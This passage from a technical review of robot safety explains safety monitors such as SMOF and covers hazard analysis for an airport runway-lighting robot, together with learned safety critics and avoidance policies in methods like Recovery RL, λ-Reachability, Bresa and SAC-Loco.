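In SMOF, an intervention is anything the monitor can do to limit what the robot does next. Some interventions bring the robot back to a safe state, while others, called interlocks, hold it in a warning state so that things don't get worse. The engineer describes each intervention by its effect and the conditions under which it works. For example, locking an arm in its folded position works only if the arm is already folded. Braking keeps the speed below the limit only if the robot has just entered the margin just below it. If the robot has been in the margin for a while, its speed may already be too close to the limit for the brakes to act in time.

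The SMOF tool then searches for a strategy, which assigns interventions to warning states. It builds up candidate strategies one warning state at a time and abandons a line of search when it has no prospect of success, a technique known as branch and bound. To check candidates it uses NuSMV, a model checker, which is a program that examines every possible sequence of states in a model. A strategy has to pass two tests. The safety test is

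$$\mathbf{AG}\,\neg\,\textit{cata},$$

which means that on every path, at every step, the robot is not in a catastrophic state. The permissiveness test is

$$\mathbf{AG}\,\mathbf{EF}\,s \quad \text{for every non-catastrophic state } s,$$

which means that wherever the robot has got to, there is still some way for it to reach $s$. Without the second test, a strategy that kept the brakes on for ever would pass.

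Masson illustrates both tests with a Kuka factory robot that has an arm on a moving platform. The arm must not be extended when the platform is moving fast. If the monitor can only brake, it can keep the robot safe by braking whenever the speed enters the margin. But the platform can then never drive fast, even with the arm folded, so this strategy fails the permissiveness test. When the engineers gave the monitor a way to lock the arm, the tool found exactly one strategy that passed. When the speed enters the margin, the monitor brakes if the arm is extended and locks the arm if it is folded.

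These interventions are much simpler than the avoidance policy that a soup robot needs. An engineer could enter "slow down gently and keep the bowl level" into the model as a single intervention, and a learned policy could carry it out. But NuSMV would not check whether the policy has the stated effect. The proof would hold only if the policy kept the bowl level every time, and someone would have to establish that separately.

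### Giving control back

SMOF's monitor switches interventions on and off as the robot enters and leaves warning states. Not every system lifts its interventions in this way. Declarative Robot Safety (DeROS), a language for safety rules, stops the robot when it breaks a rule, for example by getting too close to a person. In *ROSSMARie*, Rizwan, Reichenbach and Krueger (2023) extend DeROS to also monitor whether the robot is still breaking the rule, and to let it recover and resume its task when it no longer is. They report that robots using the extension on an industrial software platform stayed safe and completed their tasks.

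The designer needs to set a separate threshold for returning control. If the soup robot stopped when a person was 1.57 m away and set off again at 1.58 m, someone standing near that distance could make it stop and start repeatedly, which could spill the soup. The designer could instead require the person to be at least 2 m away for a full second before the robot moves again. A wider gap between the two thresholds makes the robot move more smoothly but keeps it waiting longer.

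### An airport robot with ten hazards

Masson's most complete case is a robot that the French company Sterela was developing to measure the brightness of runway lights. Airports are supposed to check these lights every month. People currently do this by hand, typically between 1 and 4 a.m., and the bright lamps strain their eyes. The robot is a four-wheeled platform with a light sensor that sticks out to one side and passes 15 to 20 cm above the lamps at up to 1.4 m/s. An operator at the end of the runway supervises the robot with a tablet but cannot see it.

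The team drew diagrams of the robot's work, with 47 messages and 24 conditions. Applying the guide words to them produced 1,623 possible deviations. The team interpreted 226 of these and judged 97 to have some severity. In one of the 97, the operator loads the wrong map and the robot plans a route through a forbidden area.

These deviations led to ten hazards. Operating rules for staff covered five of them, for example by having the control tower confirm that no planes will use the runway. The mechanical design had to address one, debris falling off the robot onto the runway, and the monitor had to deal with the other four.

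| Hazard | Invariant | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous speed | The robot stays below its maximum speed | Brake | The tool found one strategy |
| Nobody can clear the runway | The robot does not move without a working communication link | Full stop | The tool found one strategy |
| Entering a forbidden zone | The robot stays outside the zone | Full stop | No strategy passed the usual permissiveness test, so the team weakened it |
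| Collision | The robot does not hit an obstacle while moving | Full stop for tall obstacles, no right turns near low ones | The tool failed on the realistic model, so the team wrote the rules by hand |

The four strategies contain five rules, counting each response once per invariant. The team also added two invariants to stop the robot from reversing or turning sharply, because its sensors did not cover the area behind it.

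An invariant can be only indirectly related to its hazard, as the second row shows. If a plane has to make an emergency landing, the robot must get off the runway. The team first considered having it drive away by itself, but then every part involved, including the navigation, motors and battery, would have had to be highly reliable. The robot cannot measure its battery charge precisely, so it might run out of power on the way. The team therefore decided that the operator should fetch the robot, which requires knowing where it is. The robot stops as soon as it loses its communication link so that its last reported position remains correct.

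The collision invariant was the hardest because the robot has to work very close to the objects it must not hit. Its two laser scanners were mounted low on the platform and could not distinguish a lamp from a person's legs, so the robot would have had to keep away from both, which would have made it useless. The team added a third scanner higher up, on the support for the light sensor. If a low scanner detects an object and the high one does not, the object is low enough for the sensor to pass over.

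Even then, a monitor that could only stop the robot would have stopped it at every lamp. The team had to invent an intervention that prevents the robot from turning right, towards the lamps, while it measures them. This took several rounds of discussion because Sterela's engineers also had to be able to build it reliably.

The tool found a strategy for a simplified model with one small obstacle and 16 warning states. A more realistic model, with several obstacles in five zones around the robot, had 94 warning states. The thorough search could not finish on this model in a realistic time. A faster search, which can miss solutions, took four minutes and found no strategy. The team then adapted the rules from the simplified model by hand, and NuSMV confirmed that they passed both tests. A final check found no conflicts between the four strategies.

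Checking a set of rules was therefore much easier than finding one automatically, and in the hardest case finding one depended mostly on an engineer's judgement. The study took place before the robot's design was final. It produced design changes and proofs about models, but it does not report how often the finished robot had accidents.

### When no rule is acceptable

No strategy for the forbidden zone passed the usual permissiveness test, because the monitor could only intervene with a full stop. Once the monitor had stopped the robot near the zone, the robot stayed there, so the monitor kept it stopped. The robot could then never again reach the states in which it was far from the zone.

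The team accepted a weaker test, simple permissiveness, which requires only that the robot can reach each state from its starting point. In practice, a person has to move the robot before it can continue. Masson points out that it is hard to judge how much an engineer gives up by making this change. A strategy that leaves the robot unable to return to a single unimportant state and one that leaves it unable to return to any state could both pass the weaker test.

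The Kuka robot raised a different problem. Its hazard analysis produced 13 invariants, of which the monitor could handle seven. One was that the robot must not tilt an open box beyond a certain angle, a problem very similar to carrying soup. The monitor could stop the arm from rotating but had no control over the gripper. No strategy was safe, because the gripper could close on a box when it was already tilted too far. The engineers found two solutions:

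- They could apply the invariant only outside the storage area. The industrial partner considered falling parts less dangerous there because they would not fall far.
- They could let the monitor prevent the gripper from closing. The tool then found a strategy that satisfied the original invariant everywhere.

The second solution keeps the robot safer but requires a reliable way to control the gripper. The first requires nothing to be built, but the monitor must know where the robot is, and the invariant depends on what people consider an acceptable fall. A soup robot would need a similar exception to pour. *Systematic Specification of a Service Safety Monitor for Autonomous Vehicles* includes the vehicle's operating mode and surroundings in the hazard analysis from the start, which makes such exceptions less improvised.

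Often SMOF finds no strategy because its permissiveness test is too strict. By default, the robot must be able to reach every non-catastrophic state, including many it has no reason to visit. A robot that normally drives at half its maximum speed does not need to be able to reach 99% of that maximum. *Tuning permissiveness of active safety monitors for autonomous systems*, a 2018 paper from the same group, replaces this requirement with a list of what the robot must be able to do, such as drive at cruising speed or pick up an object. If there is still no strategy, the engineer can relax the requirements by having the robot move more slowly, letting it lose one ability after an intervention while keeping the others, or removing a function altogether. The customer then at least knows which function the robot is losing and why.

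For the soup robot, the list would include coming close enough to hand someone the bowl. With a fixed threshold of 1.57 m, it would always stop too far away. If the threshold depends on speed, a robot moving forward at 0.1 m/s and braking gently needs only 0.67 m, even allowing for the person suddenly walking towards it. Its arm could plausibly reach that far.

Both versions of the test show that the robot can reach a state, but not how long it will take. A soup robot that stops whenever anyone is within 4.72 m passes because everyone might eventually leave the room, even though in a busy household the soup would be cold by then. To find out how much useful work the robot can do, the designer has to measure completed tasks and delays, in simulation or in the home.

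### Languages for safety rules

Once engineers have a set of rules, they have to write them into the robot's software in a form that others can check. SMOF's output is not ideal for this. For the simplified collision model, it produced a list of 16 numbered warning states followed by long expressions that referred to those numbers. Masson's team reduced this output by hand to two short rules.

A safety function can be written in a domain-specific language, a small programming language designed for a single purpose. *Towards Rule-Based Dynamic Safety Monitoring for Mobile Robots*, by Adam, Larsen and colleagues, proposed stating safety concerns separately from the main program, in terms of behaviour that can be observed from outside. The later *Rule-based Dynamic Safety Monitoring for Mobile Robots* (2016) describes a language in which engineers write the rules that the software must obey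 and the corrective actions to take if it breaks them. The language works with ROS, a widely used system that lets the separate programs on a robot exchange messages, and experiments showed that it could enforce safe behaviour in existing robot software. The main aim was to make certification easier by giving the robot a clearly separate safety layer that people can understand.

A rule in this language can define "maximum speed exceeded" as a speed that stays above the limit for two seconds. An inspector can read the rule without knowing how the robot plans its route. The two-second condition prevents a single faulty reading from stopping the robot, but it would be dangerous in a rule about collisions. In two seconds the soup robot and the approaching person would move 5.2 m closer together, so the function would have to start counting when they were 6.77 m apart.

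With the rule language, the engineer chooses both the condition and the corrective action, and the software applies them. SMOF instead searches for the right combination and proves that, in the model, it works and leaves the robot able to move. An engineer could use SMOF to find the rules and then write them in a language like this one.

*ROSMonitoring* (2020) accepts properties written in whatever formal notation the engineer prefers. *A ROS Adapter for RTLola* (2025) connects ROS to RTLola, a language for describing how data streams should behave over time. Its developers tested it on an unmanned aircraft that used machine learning to detect people near its landing site. To reduce false alarms, the monitor compared each detection with objects in the depth images from a laser scanner. A learning robot needs such checks because an invariant about the distance to a person is only useful if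 the robot can locate people.

### Hazards missing from the list

The main objection to this method is that a list of hazards is never complete. An unlisted hazard has no invariant, margin or response, and NuSMV's proof does not cover it. This is a greater problem for a home robot than for a lathe, because homes contain pets, toys, candles and visitors, and the robot may learn new tasks after the analysis is finished.

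Masson concedes that methods of hazard analysis "are not exhaustive", but says they are systematic and cover a large number of hazards. Working through 1,623 deviations makes engineers more likely to consider hazards such as an operator loading the wrong map. But the number of deviations is a better measure of effort than of coverage, because the guide words apply only to what is in the diagrams. For example, they won't lead engineers to consider a dog if nobody has included one in the diagrams.

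Engineers can also use other methods to widen the search. According to Masson, Woodman and colleagues combined a version of HAZOP with a specific list of environmental risks. Another method, Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis, concentrates on encounters outside the robot's mission, which its developers claim cause the most damage. Researchers at the University of York tried a third method, Systems Theoretic Process Analysis, on a generic robot that works beside people. It revealed several unsafe actions besides contact between the robot and its operator, but the hazards they found tended to be abstract and hard to relate to safety constraints. For example, one possible cause of a hazard was that nobody had noticed that a new worker needed training, which no sensor on the robot could detect.

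A stronger reply to the objection is that, because of how invariants work, the list needs to include the harmful outcomes but doesn't need to include every cause. The same speed rule applies whether a robot goes too fast because of a software bug, a worn part or a mistake in a learned policy. For physical dangers the number of outcomes is fairly small, since a soup robot can hit, scald or fall on someone in a limited number of ways.

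This reply works only if the cause does not also affect the monitor. If the airport robot's monitor used the same wrong map to locate the forbidden zones, it would let the robot drive into them. The hazard analysis therefore recommended physically marking the zones, so that the robot can detect them even when its map is wrong.

A complete list of hazards would not prevent every accident either. Masson reports that a security robot at a shopping centre in Silicon Valley drove into a toddler in 2016 and slightly injured him. Any list of hazards for such a robot would include collision with a person, but the child had fallen over and the robot failed to detect him on the ground. The LAAS group's early work on monitors assumed perfect sensors, so a proof based on that assumption would not have revealed the problem.

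In *Safety of Autonomous Cognitive-oriented Robots*, Ertle (2013) studies hazards that arise when an object a robot is handling interacts dangerously with another object nearby. He found that neither research nor standards had addressed this type of hazard. Because there are far too many pairs of objects to list, he writes general rules, called Safety Principles, that are meant to hold in unforeseen situations. The robot uses them to estimate the risk of its possible next actions. Ertle accepts that even these rules may be incomplete, so he also explores having people teach the robot further risks by demonstration, using tasks such as ironing and stacking objects. Simulations and an experiment with a real robot showed that the approach can work, though he claims only that safe behaviour is feasible in principle.

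## How does a robot learn to predict and avoid one kind of danger?

An engineer can write a rule for braking near people because distance and speed are easy to measure and the stopping calculation is simple. A rule for spills would be harder to write by hand, because whether soup goes over the rim depends on how full the bowl is, how thick the soup is and how much it is already sloshing. The robot can learn from examples instead. It then needs two learned parts: a safety critic, which estimates how likely a proposed action is to end in a spill, and an avoidance policy.

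In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) paired a critic with a separate safety policy in the form that several later systems build on. They took the critic from Srinivasan and colleagues, who had used one to train a single cautious policy, and the separate safety policy from robust control, where engineers design for worst cases.

### The critic and the switching rule

Each recorded step carries a label $c_t$, which is 1 if the robot has failed in state $s_t$ and 0 otherwise. A run ends at the first failure. From these records the critic learns a risk estimate for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$:

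$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t, a_t) = c_t + (1 - c_t)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})\big].$$

If the robot has already failed, the risk is 1. Otherwise it is the average risk at the next step, multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The critic is a neural network, and training repeatedly moves its estimate for each recorded step closer to the value this rule gives. Higher risk estimates therefore spread backwards from the spill to the actions that led to it. If $\gamma = 1$, the risk is the probability that the robot ever fails, while a smaller $\gamma$ gives less weight to failures further in the future.

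At every decision, the task policy proposes an action and the critic checks it before the robot moves:

$$a_t = \begin{cases} a_t^{\text{task}} & \text{if } Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t, a_t^{\text{task}}) \le \varepsilon, \\ a_t^{\text{avoid}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $\varepsilon$ is the highest risk estimate that the designer will accept. The avoidance policy learns to choose the action with the lowest $Q_{\text{risk}}$, so the same estimate determines when it takes over and what it does next. This is efficient, but one error can affect both decisions. If the critic wrongly rates a sharp turn as safe, the avoidance policy will not take over when the task policy chooses that turn, and it may choose the turn itself.

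### A spill in three steps

The soup robot is driving into a bend, and $\gamma = 0.9$. At each step, the soup either gets closer to spilling or settles permanently.

| State of the soup | Chance that it gets worse | Risk estimate if the robot drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 50% that it starts to slosh | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.162 = 0.073 |
| Sloshing | 40% that it reaches the rim | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.162 |
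| At the rim | 50% that it spills | 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.45 |

The calculation starts from the bottom row because each estimate depends on the estimate for the next state. The true chances of a spill are 10%, 20% and 50%, and discounting makes each estimate lower than the true chance.

With $\varepsilon = 0.15$, the robot may enter the bend, and the avoidance policy takes over once the soup is sloshing. Suppose the policy slows the robot gently and cuts the chance of the soup reaching the rim from 40% to 5%. The chance of a spill from that point then falls from 20% to 2.5%. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the policy takes over only when the soup is at the rim, which achieves nothing if half of such cases end in a spill whatever the robot does. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the policy takes over before the bend, although nine times out of ten the soup would not have spilled anyway.

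The estimates change once the robot has a working avoidance policy, because the equation averages over the actions the robot will actually take next. When the soup is sloshing, slowing down has a risk estimate of 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.45 = 0.02. The estimate for entering the bend then drops from 0.073 to 0.009, so the robot can enter even under the strict threshold of 0.05. A better avoidance policy therefore makes the robot safer and allows it more actions, provided that the critic learns from the behaviour of both policies together, as it does in Recovery RL.

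### Recording the worst margin instead

A reachability value is a different kind of risk estimate. It records how close to failure the robot will come, where a critic estimates how likely failure is. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, start from a safety signal $\ell(x)$ that is positive when the robot in state $x$ is violating a constraint and negative when it isn't. For a robot that follows policy $\pi$, the value is the worst signal from now on:

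$$V^{\pi}(x_t) = \sup_{k \ge t} \ell(x_k), \qquad\text{so}\qquad V^{\pi}(x_t) = \max\{\ell(x_t),\, V^{\pi}(x_{t+1})\}.$$

For the soup, $\ell$ could be the height of the liquid relative to the rim. Suppose the height is −20 mm, −8 mm and −3 mm at successive steps, and the soup then settles. The value is −3 at all three steps, which means the soup will stay at least 3 mm below the rim. If the soup had risen 2 mm above the rim, the value would have been +2.

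On the first of these trips, a critic that learns from failure labels receives only zeros, just as it would if the soup had never moved. A reachability value can learn from the near miss, which helps because near misses are more common than accidents. But it needs a graded measure of how close the robot is to harm, and it handles chance poorly. If the soup peaks 10 mm below the rim on 99 out of 100 trips round a bend and 2 mm above it on the other, a network trained to minimise squared error will learn the average, −9.88 mm, which suggests a safe margin. A critic would learn that the risk of a spill is 1%.

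The second equation also has too many solutions to be a good basis for learning. If a robot circles for ever through safe states, then a value of 5 in every state satisfies the equation just as well as the correct answer. In 2019, Fisac and colleagues solved this by adding a discount factor:

$$V^{\pi}(x_t) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(x_t) + \gamma \max\{\ell(x_t),\, V^{\pi}(x_{t+1})\}.$$

This version has exactly one solution, which approaches the true worst margin as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

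*Agile But Safe* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a related value to protect a four-legged robot that runs at up to 3.1 m/s. The value predicts whether the robot's fast policy will reach the goal without a collision. In theory, any value below zero means success, but the researchers set the threshold at −0.05 to allow for learning errors. When the value is at or above this threshold, a recovery policy takes over. A quick search finds the speed and turning rate that bring the robot closest to its goal while keeping the value below the threshold, and the recovery policy carries them out.

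When the collision signal jumped straight from −1 to 1, the resulting value missed collisions at the sides of obstacles. The researchers therefore relabelled the last ten steps before each collision with invented margin values that rise gradually to 1.

### Guarantees before and after learning

If the critic is exactly right and the avoidance policy lowers the risk, the switching rule keeps the robot away from states where failure is likely, but failure is still possible. The chance of failure can exceed the threshold $\varepsilon$, because the critic discounts future failures. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an action with a 20% chance of causing a spill three steps later has a risk estimate of 0.146 and passes a threshold of 0.15.

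If the exact reachability value of a state is zero or below, a robot starting there will never violate the constraint, as long as it keeps following the same policy and the world behaves as it did in the calculation. States with such values form a safe set for that policy.

Neither guarantee holds in its original form when a neural network has learned the numbers from data. The network's estimates depend on how well its training data cover the states the robot meets, and an unusual bowl or a new floor can fall outside that data. Thananjeyan and colleagues leave formal guarantees to future work. Chen and colleagues prove that the exact solution of their learning equation approaches the true worst margin as one of the equation's settings approaches its limit, but their theorem does not bound the error of a particular network after a finite number of training runs.

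### Teaching with deliberate failures

A critic cannot learn what leads to failure from data that contains no failures. For Recovery RL, the researchers therefore caused failures on purpose before training on the task. In navigation tasks, they placed the robot at various points and sent it towards the nearest obstacle. In a task where a simulated arm had to pull a red block out from among others, they guided the gripper towards the block and added random jolts when it was close enough to topple something.

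Without this early training, the system did much worse on the block task. It trained on 20,000 recorded steps, but performance dropped significantly only with fewer than 1,000. A soup robot's engineers could collect similar data by spilling water in a workshop. They could not collect data on collisions with children this way, so for that class of risk they would have to rely on simulation or dummies.

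Thananjeyan and colleagues compared their system, Recovery RL, with five earlier methods that train a single policy for both the task and safety. Four of the five used the same critic and the same recorded failures, so the comparison mostly tests what the robot does with the critic. The score was the number of successes divided by the number of violations during training, with one added to each to avoid dividing by zero. Across six simulated tasks, Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method. The researchers also tested a physical surgical research robot, which had to move its tip to within 2 mm of a target without touching obstacles. Recovery RL scored 3 times higher there, but they ran each method only three times and included one of the five earlier methods.

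A method can also achieve a good ratio while completing fewer tasks. In the block task with a moving obstacle, Recovery RL was safer than the best alternative but completed the task less often.

In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when the remaining failures happened, so the critic had predicted the danger but the robot did not escape it. The researchers find this encouraging, because the robot could call a human supervisor when its critic predicts danger. That would work for a robot that can pause safely while it waits, but a robot about to spill a bowl of soup has only a fraction of a second to act.

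This kind of failure can happen because the avoidance policy took over too late or because it wasn't good enough. In the block tasks, a weak policy seems to explain at least part of the problem. The researchers tried two avoidance policies with the same kind of critic. One used a learned model of how objects move to plan several steps ahead, and the other chose an action directly from the current state. The planning policy performed clearly better. The researchers suspect that planning ahead makes up for some of the critic's errors.

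### Checking during a movement

Recovery RL checks an action once, before the robot starts it. If someone bumps the robot halfway through, the robot can't react until its next decision. *Bresa* (Zhang, Solak and Ajoudani, 2025) moves the check into the fast control loop, which sends commands to the motors. The task policy still chooses whole movements at a slow rate, but the controller divides each movement into small pieces, and the critic checks every piece and can interrupt the movement. In a simulated navigation task, a movement of 3 units got 15 checks instead of one.

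The baseline had the same two policies and a critic, but checked only once per decision. The team trained each system 12 times, with 120 attempts at the navigation task each time. Bresa averaged 61.75 successes and 1.08 collisions, against 12.50 and 2.08 for the baseline. In the second task, a robot arm had to push a peg through a maze by touch alone, without pressing harder than 30 newtons. Over 500 attempts, Bresa averaged 81.6 successes and 165.6 violations, against 10.5 and 271.1 for the baseline.

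More frequent checks helped, but in the maze the robot still pressed too hard in a third of its attempts. The paper's most impressive results come from the best of the 12 trained systems, which succeeded in 98% of 200 simulated tests, with two violations. After further training, it completed all ten runs on a real arm without a violation, including some with added obstacles or a person pushing the arm with a stick. Ten runs are too few to tell us much about safety, because a system with a true violation rate of about 25% could plausibly achieve the same result.

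Bresa also depends heavily on numbers that people set by hand. For the maze, the threshold was 0.45 and the discount factor for safety was 0.675. Even with a perfect critic, a violation certain to happen three decisions from now would have a risk estimate of $0.675^3 = 0.31$, so the robot would carry on. A certain violation two decisions away would have an estimate of 0.46, just enough to trigger a takeover. The two settings determine how far ahead the safety function can respond, and two decisions might be plenty to move away from a wall but far too few to stop a heavy robot. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is very sensitive to such settings and that the best ones may differ between tasks.

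For the navigation task, they also discarded safe examples until at least 5% of the rest were violations, because otherwise the critic had too few to learn from. This makes the critic overestimate risk, which a designer needs to correct for. Suppose violations make up 1% of the original data, and discarding safe examples at random raises this to 5%. An action that really leads to a violation 10% of the time will then do so in about 37% of the remaining examples. With the team's navigation threshold of 0.30, the robot would treat that action as too dangerous. Later training on the robot's own experience can reduce the error, but until then the critic will raise false alarms.

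### Learning to evade first

In Recovery RL, the avoidance policy develops alongside one task policy. Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues instead trained a robot arm to avoid collisions before giving it any task (*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles*, 2024). Each training episode started from a random position and speed and lasted two seconds. The arm earned reward for keeping its distance from moving objects, fixed objects and its own links. The researchers then froze this policy and reused it.

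To decide whether a task action is safe, their system runs a background simulation of the action followed by a stretch of evasive movement. If the simulated arm hits nothing, the real action can go ahead. Even if the next task action turns out to be dangerous, the robot already has an escape route that worked in simulation. The test checks whether the avoidance policy could still rescue the robot, not whether the task policy will fail, so a careless task policy can keep control as long as a rescue is still possible.

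The researchers tested this in three simulated settings, with a task policy that moved the robot at random. The table gives the average time until a collision.

| Setting | No protection | Braking only | Learned evasion, simulated 2 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects on fixed orbits | 2.6 s | 13.9 s | More than 2,000 s |
| Balls thrown at the robot | 3.3 s | 21.3 s | 160 s |
| A person reaching for random points | 3.4 s | 31.9 s | 72 s |

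Braking prevented the arm from hitting itself or the table, so every remaining collision was with something that moved into it. A stationary arm can't dodge a ball, which supports the argument that each danger needs a response suited to it.

The time to a collision in the last row is only 72 seconds mainly because the simulation could not reliably predict the person's movements. When the researchers made those movements predictable, so that the simulation always matched what happened next, the time rose to more than 2,000 seconds. Extending the simulation to three seconds did not help with an unpredictable person, as the time to a collision was then 65 seconds.

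Simulating two seconds ahead also took two to five times as long as the movement, which is too slow for a real robot. Kiemel and colleagues therefore trained a risk network, a type of safety critic, on the outcomes of many simulated attempts to avoid a collision. The network learned to predict whether following the avoidance policy would end in a collision. With it, the whole system needed less than a fifth of the available time.

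The researchers compared several ways of using such a network. Checking only the robot's current state tended to trigger the avoidance policy too late, when the robot was already in a risky position. Checking the predicted next state gave the longest time between collisions for a given number of interventions. But this method requires a forecast of where the obstacles will be, which the researchers assumed was available in their tests.

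With the risk network in place, the arm learned to reach for target points. In the setting with a person, it still had a collision every 96 to 191 seconds, depending on the threshold and the type of network, which is far too often for a robot near people. Stricter thresholds also made the arm reach targets more slowly. In the setting with thrown balls, the robot trained with a threshold that initially replaced 15% of its actions reached 0.70 targets per second and had a collision every 69 seconds. With a threshold that initially replaced 30%, it reached 0.52 targets per second and had a collision every 89 seconds. Extra caution gains little in this setting because no position is permanently safe from thrown balls.

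The team reused the same avoidance policies and risk networks, without retraining them, while the arm learned to drop balls into moving basketball hoops. In the setting with a person, the arm scored 1.19 hoops per second and had a collision less than once in 20,000 seconds. It collided far less often than in the reaching task, possibly because it could score while staying clear of the person, whereas the reaching task sent it to random points. An avoidance policy can therefore be reused on a new task, but the collision rate may be different.

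A trial on a real arm showed that the system is fast enough, but the space station and asteroid it had to avoid were assumed to move as they had in training. The trial therefore provides no evidence about how the system handles unexpected obstacles.

### Can the avoidance policy still succeed?

*SAC-Loco* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar test to falls. Its four-legged robot normally follows a compliant policy, which walks at a commanded speed and gives way when someone pushes or pulls the robot. A second policy restores balance after a push that is too strong for the first policy to handle. The critic estimates the chance that the second policy can still restore balance, and that policy takes over when the estimate falls below 0.9.

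To generate failures for training, the researchers ran the compliant policy in simulation with random pushes and saved the last 150 time steps before each fall. They trained the balance policy starting from these moments. They then ran the finished balance policy from the same moments, recorded whether it kept the robot upright, and trained the critic on the results.

The balance policy also had help from physics. A standard model of balance shows how far a robot must shift the centre of its supporting feet to withstand a push:

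$$\delta x = v\sqrt{\frac{z}{g}} + \frac{F z}{m g},$$

where $v$ is the robot's speed, $z$ the height of its body, $F$ the force, $m$ its mass and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. A 15 kg robot with its body 0.25 m off the ground, moving at 1 m/s under a push of 300 N in the same direction, must shift its feet by about 0.67 m. Training rewarded the policy for getting there quickly and for turning the robot in line with the force, because it can withstand a stronger push along its length than from the side.

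The researchers compared the system in simulation with two earlier controllers, HAC-Loco and FACET, which they had rebuilt and trained with the same pushes. The table shows how often each one stayed upright.

| Force | SAC-Loco | HAC-Loco | FACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 N | 100% | 99.74% | 99.96% |
| 200–300 N | 99.30% | 67.31% | 80.84% |
| 500–600 N | 84.11% | 18.22% | 35.93% |

The researchers then removed parts of their system to find out which ones mattered. For forces of 300 to 600 N, the full system stayed upright 90.77% of the time. This fell to 68.38% when a simple rule replaced the critic and switched policies whenever the body tilted faster than 1 radian per second. It fell to 30.96% when the balance policy had to learn without the physics model. The learned critic was better than the simple rule, but the quality of the avoidance policy mattered more. For forces below 300 N,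 the rule was almost as good as the critic, at 99.42% against 99.71%.

The critic did not seem to cause many unnecessary takeovers. Below 200 N, changing the threshold made almost no difference, which suggests that the balance policy rarely took control. This is reassuring because the critic had learned only from moments before falls and might have misjudged ordinary walking. Even a low rate of false alarms would matter, because the robot runs its policies 50 times a second, and a false alarm on one check in a thousand would interrupt it every 20 seconds.

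Zhang and colleagues had a person try to pull a real robot over with a rope. They recorded five falls for each earlier controller, at average peak forces of 120 N for HAC-Loco and 194 N for FACET. The robot did not fall with SAC-Loco, but the paper does not state how many pulls it withstood or how hard they were.

### Earlier warnings for a humanoid

The robot has to recognise danger early to switch to the avoidance policy in time, but the usual method of learning a reachability value is slow. Each update passes information back by only one step. If a humanoid loses its footing and hits the ground 50 steps later, it takes many updates before the value at the first stumble reflects the fall.

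λ-Reachability looks at a longer stretch of each recorded run. For each state, it picks a random number of steps $n$ and takes the worst safety signal over those steps. Sometimes it also includes the network's own estimate for the state at the end of the stretch, and the longer the stretch, the less often it does so. A setting called $\lambda$ controls the average length, which is $1/(1-\lambda)$ steps. At $\lambda = 0.99$, the average is 100 steps.

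Chen and colleagues tested this on a Unitree G1 humanoid, first in simulation and then on a real robot that they pushed or threw balls at. The table shows how often the value indicated that a state was safe when the robot was heading for a violation.

| Test | One-step learning | λ-Reachability |
|---|---|---|
| Balance on flat ground, simulated | 49.31% | 0.21% |
| Balance on rough ground, simulated | 59.68% | 6.49% |
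| Balance and thrown balls, simulated | 60.47% | 6.12% |
| Balance on flat ground, real robot | 45.21% | 20.31% |
| Balance and thrown balls, real robot | 72.20% | 30.54% |

The value performs much better than one-step learning in every test, but much worse on the real robot than in simulation. On the real robot, it missed a fifth of the dangerous states in the balance test and almost a third in the test with balls, even though a motion-capture system tracked each ball. The warning may still have come in these cases. In the test with balls, the value gave on average 74% of the longest possible warning time, compared with 14% for one-step learning.

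Looking further ahead sometimes raised the miss rate. On the real robot, the lowest miss rate for balance was 18.77%, at $\lambda = 0.5$, which corresponds to looking ahead only two steps on average. The researchers suggest that noisy sensors make long forecasts of the robot's own movements unreliable, whereas a tracked ball follows a smooth path. If they are right, the best setting depends on the class of risk, which is a reason to train a separate risk estimate for each. However, their test with balls combined balance and collisions into one value by taking the worse of the two signals.

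Neither the miss rate nor the warning time measures false alarms, since a monitor that warned constantly would score perfectly on both. Such a monitor would do badly on the paper's other measure, the error in the predicted margin, but that error does not show how often a robot would interrupt its work unnecessarily. The researchers also did not train an avoidance policy, so it is unknown how many of the falls and collisions an earlier warning would have prevented.

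## Do separately learned safety skills work better than one policy?

Most of the learned safety functions described so far handle one kind of danger. A soup robot needs several, so its designer must choose between training a separate skill for each danger and training one policy that does the task and avoids every danger. In the most direct test, Ak, Aksoy and Sariel (2023) used both approaches to train a robot to stir a bowl, as reported in *Learning Failure Prevention Skills for Safe Robot Manipulation*. The single policy was slightly safer but stirred less well than the separate skills.

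### A skill for each kind of failure

The robot was a Baxter, a two-armed humanoid, with a spoon attached to its gripper. In simulation, it stirred 40 small balls in a bowl. A ball could spill over the rim, or the bowl could slide away or overturn.

The researchers began with a base skill, their term for a task policy. They fixed the bowl in place so that the robot only had to learn to stir. The policy's inputs were the spoon's position relative to the bowl and a number that tracked the phase of the stirring cycle. Its output was a small horizontal movement of the spoon. Every 50 milliseconds, the robot received a reward equal to the total distance the balls had moved, not counting any that had left the bowl.

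They then released the bowl and wrote a risk estimate by hand for each failure. Each estimate is either "safe" or "risky" based on one measurement, with separate thresholds for taking over and for returning control.

| Failure | Measurement | Risky above | Safe again below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding | Distance of the bowl from its starting place | 5 cm | 2 cm |
| Overturning | Tilt of the bowl | About 17° | About 6° |
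| Spilling | Largest share of any ball's volume outside the bowl | 0.66 | 0.33 |

For each failure, the robot learned a failure prevention skill, which is an avoidance policy. This skill had the same inputs as the stirring skill plus the measurement for its own failure. Its reward at each step was

$$R = 1 - \rho,$$

where $\rho$ is 1 if the risk estimate is "risky" and 0 if it is "safe". The robot therefore earned nothing for stirring while it learned these skills, only for getting out of danger and staying out.

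Ordinary stirring rarely produces risky states, so the researchers started every training episode in one. To train the skill that prevents sliding, they moved the bowl to a random place. To train the skill that prevents overturning, they had the robot push the spoon in a random direction until the bowl tilted too far. For spilling, the robot moved the spoon around until a ball had almost left the bowl.

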